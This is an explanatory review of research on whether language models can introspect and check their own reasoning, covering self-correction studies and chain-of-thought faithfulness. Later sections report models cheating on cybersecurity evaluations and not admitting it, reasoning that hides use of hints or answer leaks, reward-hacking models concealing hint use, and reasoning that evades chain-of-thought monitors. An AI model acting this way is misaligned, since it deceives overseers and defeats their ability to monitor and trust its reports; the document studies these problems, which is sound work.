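# Can AI systems evaluate their own reasoning from the inside?

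## What does it mean for a language model to evaluate its own reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models, and most now write out their reasoning before they answer. A model can read that reasoning back as input and criticise it as it would anyone else's. But the written reasoning leaves out much of the computation that determines an answer. A further question is whether a model can also monitor that computation, and tell from its internal states that a step was a guess or that an answer is probably wrong. Most experiments on this question date from 2024 or later. They test what a model can detect, report and use, and leave aside whether any model is conscious.

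### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose a language model receives the prompt "Is 91 a prime number?" The right answer is no, since 91 is 7 times 13, although it looks like a prime. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural network internals, describes it as a channel that all the layers share.

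Each layer makes two additions to the stream. An attention module lets every position draw in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "number" can come to carry something about "91" and "prime". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately, and often supplies stored facts. Write h(ℓ) for the residual stream after layer ℓ and h′(ℓ) for its value once attention has made its addition. Leaving out a rescaling step,

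h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)).

So the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, and "internal state" in this field nearly always means some pattern in them.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to draw one token, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. The software adds the token, perhaps "No", to the end of the text and runs the computation again for the next one. Each pass uses the text so far and, through attention, vectors computed at earlier positions, so a later token can depend on earlier internal states that no reader of the text can see.

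Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers in its matrices. Pre-training adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text, and post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Researchers fine-tune the model to change a particular behaviour, which means training it a little further on a narrow set of examples. They often do this by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, while keeping the original weights fixed. Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before or alongside its answer. Each token in this text becomes input to later passes, so the model can work out an intermediate result once and then read it from the text.

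Researchers can also examine the activations directly. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from them, such as whether a statement is true. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. The results are rough because intermediate layers may store information in a different format from the last one. A steering vector changes the activations. To make one, researchers average the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as requests the model refuses and requests it accepts, and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream while the model runs. If the model refuses more often, the vector's direction has some causal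 influence on refusal.

So it can easily happen that a probe separates a model's sound answers from its unsound ones while the model's output doesn't use the difference. Much of the debate about introspection concerns this gap.

### Reading the text, reporting a state, using a state

Suppose a model answers, "91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime." If a user asks it to check, it may reread the sentence and notice that it never tried 7. Any competent reader could do the same from the text alone. The model would need a different ability to report correctly that "prime" and "not prime" had been almost equally probable when it chose its answer, because the text doesn't show those probabilities. A third ability would be to respond to the near-tie by trying 7 and changing the answer, whether or not the model said it was unsure.

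*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologists John Flavell and Thomas Nelson in defining metacognition as the ability to monitor and control one's own cognitive processes. In the example, reporting the near-tie is monitoring, and doing the extra division is control.

Evidence that a model can monitor its reasoning does not show whether it can control it. Aoki and colleagues tested a demanding form of control, the ability to alter one's own activations at will. They told four open-weight models to repeat one fixed sentence for fifty turns while maximising a score, without disclosing that the score came from a probe on the activations that measured, for example, how positive the sentence registered. Since the words had to stay the same, only a change in the activations could raise the score. On one set of sentences, the positivity reading drifted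 upwards whether the score rewarded positivity, penalised it or came from random numbers. Across all the tests, the feedback made some statistically significant differences, but these were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. These results provide little evidence about the more ordinary kind of control, in which a model rechecks a step after a sign of trouble, because it could do that without deliberately changing any internal state.

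To evaluate its own reasoning, a model needs a state that bears on whether the reasoning is sound, and some way for that state to change what the model does next. It does not strictly need to report the state in words. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, Lindsey (2026) points out that people who cannot speak or write presumably still introspect. Many of the experiments still rely on verbal reports because models produce them so readily, which raises the old problem of how far to trust these reports.

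### People invent explanations too

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, on how well people can explain their own behaviour. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet no one gave position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

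They also described a 1931 experiment in which a psychologist named Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution is to put a weight on a cord and set it swinging. People who were stuck typically found this solution within 45 seconds of Maier casually setting a cord in motion, but fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Before giving this hint, Maier showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found didn't help. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. Even the people who named the real cause may have picked it because it was plausible, so a correct explanation is weak evidence of introspection if the same person would have accepted a false one.

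Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, reads Nisbett and Wilson's work as suggesting that people who report why they responded as they did draw on an implicit common-sense theory of what causes what, which an onlooker could also apply. Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) notes that they denied access only to the causes of behaviour and attitudes, and held that people know their current sensations and the attitudes themselves with near certainty. They also admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that most of their own predictions about what would influence people had failed, so they did no better than their subjects. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call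 the article's legacy mixed because it is perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet they found no experimental programme that continued it.

Language models call for extra caution because they can learn from people's accounts to produce a convincing account of their own process, whether or not anything in their activations corresponds to it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description included brainstorming, imagery and several other steps, and ended with a revision stage that involved reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. Its training text, however, contains many accounts by people of how they write, some of them no doubt as unreliable as the stocking buyers'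 reasons.

### What self-knowledge might consist in

How strict a test a model should face depends partly on what introspection is in people, and philosophers disagree about that. Locke and Kant described an inner sense that perceives the mind's own operations roughly as sight perceives objects, and in the twentieth century David Armstrong described a similar self-scanning process in the brain. On David Rosenthal's higher-order account, being aware of a mental state means having a further thought about it rather than perceiving it. Peter Carruthers, who is more sceptical, argues that people find out what they believe and want largely by interpreting themselves, with the same inferences they use on others, although they can introspect inner speech and mental images. Nisbett and Wilson's results fit his view well.

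If Carruthers is right, a model that reads its own transcript and draws a sensible conclusion about itself is doing roughly what people do when they work out their own beliefs. But an inner sense or a higher-order thought would require some part of the network to represent the network's own states.

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. Gemini's account of writing the elephant poem doesn't meet this definition. They do accept a case in which Gemini Pro 1.0, running at a low sampling temperature, judged from the evenness of its own responses that the temperature was probably low. The causal link exists because the temperature affected the responses on which Gemini based its report.

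### Four criteria for a report

Lindsey's definition requires more. For example, suppose the model answers the question about 91 and then adds "I was not sure of that", which is true because the probabilities of the two answers had been nearly equal.

The first criterion is accuracy, meaning the report must be true. The second is grounding, meaning the report must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. If post-training had taught the model to attach "I was not sure" to every answer about prime numbers, it would have added the remark to a confident answer too, and the remark would be true here only by luck. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because training taught it the phrase.

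Internality, the third criterion, rules out reports that depend on the reported state only through the model's own output. If the answer had begun "Hmm, probably prime", the model could have inferred its uncertainty from the word "probably". The report would still be grounded, because the near-tie caused it, but only through text from which any reader could draw the same inference. The temperature case fails for the same reason. Accuracy, grounding and internality together define introspection in a workable, ordinary sense as an accurate self-report caused, inside the model, by the state it describes.

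Lindsey adds a fourth requirement, metacognitive representation. If an experimenter stimulates neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model starts with "I am thinking about", and the push supplies "love". The report is true and its cause is internal, but nothing in the model registered the state until the word came out. Likewise, a near-tie between two answers might just make hesitant phrases more probable. Lindsey therefore asks a question that the state cannot answer by itself, such as whether the model detects any unexpected thought, because an impulse to say "love" does not produce a "yes". When Lindsey added vectors for known concepts to Claude Opus 4.1's activations and asked questions of this sort, the model detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials at the best settings. Lindsey grants that such evidence for a metacognitive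 representation is indirect.

All this concerns current states, but a model may also correctly answer general questions about itself, such as whether it tends to take risks or how it would respond to a hypothetical prompt. Lindsey prefers to call this self-knowledge or self-modelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a similar distinction in philosophy, where introspection covers only present or very recent states of mind.

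### Privileged access

Internality concerns what the model has already written, but the prompt can also reveal how the model is likely to evaluate its reasoning. Anyone who knows that 91 looks prime could predict that a model asked about it might be unsure. The remark "I was not sure" could then be accurate and internally caused without giving an outsider any new information.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, build their definition on this point. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person correctly announces a fever, and the fever did cause the announcement, but few would call that introspection. They then reran the sampling-temperature test on four GPT and Gemini models, asking for "factual", neutral or "crazy" sentences at settings from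 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, models judged their own temperature no better than other models' temperatures, and no better than chance. So the case that Comșa and Shanahan had accepted is unreliable even as an inference from text.

Song and colleagues propose defining introspection as a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than a third party without special knowledge could get it through any process using the same amount of computation or less. The definition limits computation because an outsider with the weights and enough computing power could recover almost any activation, but a model that gets the same information with less computation still has a useful advantage. Taken literally, the definition would count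 a shortcut to the value of a single neuron as introspection, and Song and colleagues allow that one may want to exclude such low-level states. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) calls Comșa and Shanahan's definition "thin" and Song and colleagues' "thicker".

Aoki and colleagues set a condition for privileged access that does not refer to cost. An observer who has only the model's input and output texts must be unable to recover the quantity reliably, while the model can reach it because its internal states encode it. They compare this to hunger, which a person can feel directly but others must infer from a face, a remark or a measurement. Under either condition, the result depends a good deal on how much the observer may see. Someone who can run a model a thousand times on the same question and count the answers knows far more about it than someone who has read one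 conversation. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests, for its own experiments, training a different model to predict the first model's responses and seeing whether it does as well. Researchers still dispute whether language models have privileged access at all.

### Second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that privileged access is necessary for introspection but deny that it is sufficient. A transformer computes everything from its activations. It uses its own internal representation of sentiment to classify a film review as positive, for example, and this is not usually called introspection. The authors also require second-order computation, which is processing that represents something about another internal state, such as that an answer came from guessing. They compare this to reflection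 in programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, in addition to using the values as an ordinary program does.

A mechanism much simpler than self-monitoring can produce a reliable report. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. If tampering tends to lengthen the vector, the rule will detect tampering well without monitoring the state itself. They liken such a mechanism to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the bend a representation of temperature adds little unless a larger system uses it as one. Similarly, a small circuit might respond whenever the top two scores are close and raise the probability of "I was not sure". That report would pass as accurate, grounded and internal, and on a question whose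 difficulty isn't apparent, it might well pass as privileged access too. The circuit could even answer a yes-or-no question like Lindsey's correctly. Lindsey takes the extra step from state to "yes" as a hint of metacognition, while Singh and colleagues think a simple detector explains it equally well.

They concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation, in part because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. But they list three signs that would count as evidence for it. The internal feature should respond to the relevant range of cases, other processes in the model should use it as information about the model's own processing (to hedge an answer, for example), and the feature should be separable from the cue that normally triggers it. In the example about 91, the top two scores might be close because they belong to two wordings of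 the same answer, "No" and "It is not". A circuit that tracked only the closeness of the scores would wrongly register this as doubt about the answer.

A crude alarm that went off at bad steps would be useful even if it didn't meet the second-order demand, so the demand may look excessive to someone who only wants better answers. Song and colleagues chose their definition with practical uses in mind, such as doing without an external evaluator. But the wordings case is a practical problem as well as a conceptual one. An alarm that goes off when scores are closely matched will interrupt sound answers that have two natural phrasings, and it will miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

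## How well can a model check its reasoning by re-reading what it wrote?

Re-reading is the baseline that any internal monitoring would have to beat. Models do catch errors this way, as when one notices that it never tried dividing 91 by 7. But they also change right answers to wrong ones, and a model that is usually right can introduce more errors by checking than it fixes.

### Why writing steps down helps

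During one pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. If layer 40 of a 50-layer network works out that 91 divided by 7 is 13, the ten layers above can use the result, but layer 1 can't. Once the model writes the result down, the new tokens enter the next pass at layer 1, so all 50 layers can use them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, analysed the benefit of writing out reasoning as a gain in serial computation, where each step needs the result of the one before. Without a chain of thought, the number of layers limits how many such steps a model can take. With T written tokens, the number can grow to T. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained transformers on tasks such as composing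 a long series of permutations. A few layers were enough when the networks wrote out intermediate steps, but without those steps they needed many layers or failed outright. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps proportional to the length of the input gives a transformer a clear new ability, but a number that grows only with the logarithm of the length adds very little.

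The written tokens also serve as working memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that proofs in which a transformer imitates a general-purpose computer rely on the generated text to hold the history of the computation, because the network has nowhere else to keep it. These proofs concern what a transformer could do with suitable weights, which training may not produce. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a written step may be wrong and that later passes may not use it. A model can therefore have ample working memory for checking its work without doing so.

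### What backtracking adds

Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought, usually with reinforcement learning. In the common version, the model writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and training makes the solutions that end correctly more probable. Although the reward depends only on the final answer, the influential open model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) appeared to learn on its own how to reconsider. The paper reports that words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became more frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

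Later work makes that reading doubtful. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the underlying DeepSeek model already wrote "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning, and that more self-reflection afterwards did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models without the word, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of them. Most models that use the word learned it from earlier training on text that already contained such reasoning. Counting the word is therefore a poor way to measure self-correction, which a model can also do without writing "wait".

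Kou and colleagues also tested whether "wait" signals an error when it does appear. They gave the open model OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with one inserted arithmetic error, and checked whether the word appeared in the next two sentences the model wrote. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards it followed 73.7% and 25.4%, so the model had become much better at reacting to errors but also somewhat more likely to interrupt correct reasoning.

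*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reconsidering changes a model's answer by marking each candidate answer in 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models. In over 90% of cases, the next candidate was the same as the one before it. Changes from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2% of cases. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models also reconsidered more on easy problems than on hard ones. These figures exclude backtracking before the first candidate, so they probably understate how much backtracking contributes overall.

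Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, with the same number of training tokens each time. Models trained on the longest versions were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3. They suggest that the extra text exposes a model to more ways of solving the same problem.

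Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, compared the first full solution in a trace with the later ones and reached a more negative result. They left out cases in which both were right. In the remaining cases, later solutions replaced a correct first solution with a wrong one 13% to 21% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, and corrected a wrong one 1% to 7% of the time. Kang and colleagues compared the first candidate with the final answer and found a small gain in every model. Part of the disagreement may come from how each team divided up the traces.

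The timing of a change in strategy also seems to matter. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied more than a million reasoning traces and found that models rarely changed strategy partway through, and that doing so seldom improved accuracy. But accuracy reliably rose when they triggered a change at moments of high entropy, meaning the model had spread its probability over many options. The written text doesn't show entropy, so this method used information that a model could not get by re-reading.

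### When a second look lowers accuracy

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) report the best-known negative result in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again using the review, with no outside feedback. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On a set of common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

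Earlier studies had reported gains from much the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to using the correct answers to decide when to stop. GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K under that condition, because the procedure never changed a right answer. They also argued that any method that calls a model several times should be compared with a majority vote over the same number of responses. When they tested a method in which copies of GPT-3.5 debate each other, the debate scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine scored 88.2%.

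Newer models correct themselves better, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested self-correction on models that included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On one task, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, answers are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. The benefit was much smaller where answers are hard to check. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of all answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of 1.3 percentage points. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with a majority vote, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

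Developers have also begun to train models to check reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to find faults in mathematical proofs, including its own, and to fix them before submitting a final version. A further check on whether the reported faults were real greatly reduced the number of invented ones, which can do a lot of damage when most of the work is sound.

### Flagging wrong answers and sparing right ones

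Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the trade-off. Let A be the share of answers that are right at first, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − A) × R − A × H.

Suppose a checker flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The model redoes each flagged answer, which fixes half of the flagged wrong answers and spoils half of the flagged right ones. The repair rate R is therefore 30% of wrong answers, and the harm rate H is 5% of right ones. If the model starts with 80 right answers out of 100, it repairs 6 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones, a net gain of 2. If it starts with 90 right, it repairs 3 and spoils 4.5 on average, a net loss of 1.5. The break-even starting accuracy is R / (R + H), or about 86%. As the model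 improves past that point, the same checker becomes harmful unless its false alarms also become rarer. If it flagged only 5% of right answers, the model that starts at 90 would gain 0.75.

Zhang tested revision on 29 open models and found that it sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose 25.5 points from 17.4%, even though the model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. On BoolQ, the larger Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones. When the prompt pressed models harder to switch answers, harmful changes increased more than helpful ones.

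A checker could reduce the damage by finding the faulty step and keeping the sound steps before it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built a procedure to do this and tested it on eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and six benchmarks in mathematics, science and common sense. The model writes its solution in labelled steps and then judges whether the answer is right. If not, it identifies the first faulty step and redoes the solution from that step on. The process repeats until the model accepts an answer, can't find a faulty step, or reaches a set number of rounds.

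Samanta and colleagues first let the procedure use the correct answers, so that the model worked only on solutions that were wrong. Accuracy rose by 20% to 40% over ordinary chain of thought, although part of the gain came from writing in separate steps. With labelled steps, the models went back far enough to remove the first error in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% when they had to quote the faulty passage from ordinary running text. Removing the first error made a successful repair two to four times as likely. The researchers used three stronger models to locate the first error, and all three chose the same step only 51% of the time. The comparison between the two formats is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

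The results were much worse when the model had to judge its own answers. Samanta and colleagues tried a single judgement and three ways of combining nine judgements:

| Redo the answer if | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers spared | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single judgement is "wrong" | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| any of nine is "wrong" | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
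| most of nine are "wrong" | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| all nine are "wrong" | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

A stricter rule spares more right answers but misses more wrong ones, and under every rule the models spoil right answers at a higher rate than they fix wrong ones. By Zhang's formula, the single-judgement rates imply a net loss of accuracy for any model that starts above about 36%. The judgements also became less useful with each round, because the models got steadily worse at recognising the right answers still being checked.

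Most of the damage occurred when the loop ended without a clear verdict. When the model called an answer wrong but couldn't find the faulty step, the procedure had turned 51.3% of the initially correct answers into wrong ones. When the model ran out of rounds, the figure was 77.4%. Samanta and colleagues restored the original answer in both situations, which turned the average loss into a gain. The revised procedure beat two earlier self-correction methods on every model except the smallest. They leave open whether it works because the model understands its errors or because it makes well-organised new attempts.

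Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, offers some evidence that a model can fix a wrong answer on a new attempt without recognising the error. Li collected wrong answers to harder GSM8K problems from three older models, then asked each model to judge whether its solution was correct and, in a separate prompt, to correct any errors. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% but repaired 29.1%. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three, repaired 16.7%, which Li takes as a sign that stronger models make deeper errors, but 5 repairs out of 30 errors are too few to support much. Li also tested recognition only on wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%.

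### Errors in the model's own turn

Models often correct a mistake in a user's message but leave the same mistake uncorrected in their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting identical errors in both places. When a user's message stated that 1 + 1 is 3, a model explained that the answer is 2. When the model's own reply began with the same statement, it ended its turn without correcting it. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, models corrected errors an average of 64.5% less often when the errors were in their own turn, a gap that Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct these errors.

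Training data explains much of the gap. Ordinary post-training examples almost never show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. After Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces with many such corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Reasoning models have little or no blind spot. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. But every item in Tsui's main datasets contains an error, so these results do not measure how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

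Tsui also computed the average difference between a model's activations when errors appeared in its own turn and when the same errors appeared in the user's turn. Subtracting this difference from the residual stream made two models correct more of their own errors, even though the text was unchanged. Whether a model corrects a visible mistake therefore depends partly on an internal state that represents whose turn the mistake is in.

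Inserted errors may exaggerate the problem. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, altered steps in models' chains of thought and found that a range of open models often recovered, including some not trained for long reasoning. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed on their own and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. So presenting natural errors as a user's would help models catch only a minority of them, and the models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

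*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than the same outputs labelled as another model's. Giving the text to a fresh copy of the model as someone else's work might reduce this leniency. But even an impartial reader can judge only the written reasoning, which may leave out what actually produced the answer.

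## What does written reasoning leave out?

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps, but it gives a false explanation of how it does so. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the calculation by following how components influence one another in a more readable approximation of the network, where each component responds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. One route estimated the sum as somewhere near 92, while a parallel route found the last digit from what amounts to a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

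Claude's explanation of how it adds, like Gemini's account of writing its elephant poem, matches the way people describe the task. Claude could learn this explanation from its training text, but it had to develop its own method for adding numbers in a single pass.

Claude gave this account after it had answered. If it had written out the column sum first, the carried 1 would have become input to later passes, and the model might have used it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also examined steps that Claude wrote before its answer. They asked for the cosine of a large number, multiplied by 5 and rounded down. Claude can't work out such a cosine without a calculator, but it wrote a value anyway, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation behind it. When the user mentioned having got 4 by hand, Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which leads to 4, and the trace showed that it had worked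 backwards from the user's answer. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, which is easy to work out, the trace matched the written step.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. The cosine solution is unfaithful, but rereading it would not reveal this, because the arithmetic, 5 × 0.8 = 4, is correct. Traces of the network's computation also have limits. They describe an approximation of the network, and the researchers who made them said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

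### Hints that change the answer

An easier way to test faithfulness is to change something in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions. Across 13 reasoning tasks, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

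The model's written reasoning changed to support the answer that the examples favored. In one question, the model had to judge whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". With ordinary examples, it answered that this was plausible because shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. When every example had the answer (A), and (A) was "implausible" for this question, the model wrote that "eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

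Those models did not have the long reasoning training that became common later. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models that had it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. The hint was, for example, a statement that a Stanford professor favoured the option, or metadata or grading code that contained the answer. The researchers kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted option and counted how often its reasoning acknowledged using the hint. They corrected for chance switches, estimated from how often the model switched to an option the hint did not favour.

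Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When the hint involved improper access to the answer, the rates were 20% and 29%. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, since Claude's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens when it left out the hint and 1,439 when it acknowledged it. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

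Chen and colleagues also trained models in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six settings, their written reasoning mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time.

When a model's written reasoning omits a hint that influenced its answer, the model may have represented that influence internally but left it out of the text. The omission isn't necessarily concealment, because the hint may instead have made one answer more probable without anything in the network representing its influence, much as the position of the stockings swayed Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. An introspective model would have something to report only in the first case. Hint experiments can't distinguish the two cases because they compare only prompts and outputs.

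Newer tests examine shortcuts that models find for themselves. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, such as by looking up answers online or probing the evaluation software. They often did not discuss this in their chain of thought, and some wrote hardly any reasoning before cheating. When asked afterwards, models identified their own cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

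These results are closer to ordinary use than the hint experiments, but they reveal less about causes. An experimenter who plants a hint can remove it and see whether the answer changes. When a model finds its own shortcut, the records show what it did but not why, and a simple action may have needed little deliberation.

OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models did. The statement is in the model's system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes.

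### Reasoning without written steps

Researchers measure how much a model can do without written reasoning by giving it increasingly difficult problems and telling it to answer immediately. Greenblatt (2025) did this with math problems in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* and expressed the results as the time a person would need. Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, solved half of the problems that would take a strong school competitor about 3.5 minutes. The length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, and nobody timed real people, so the trend is more informative than the exact length.

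OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pre-training. The study uses a measure called perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of zero. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026) reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of company code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model.

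OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pre-training reason better without a chain of thought. One plausible explanation is that much ordinary text gives a result without the working. To predict that result as the next token, a model must do the working inside a single pass, so training it to predict better also trains it to reason without writing out the steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and argues that all the leading developers should publish both perplexity and reasoning performance without a chain of thought. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, so the correlation alone doesn't show which change improved their unwritten reasoning.

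Some changes of architecture also let models do more reasoning without writing it down. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026), OpenAI recently altered its models so that they can compute for longer before each token of the chain of thought. draganover cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. The loop returns results from the upper layers to layer 1 without the model writing them down. Four rounds through 50 layers would allow up to 200 successive steps per token, instead of 50.

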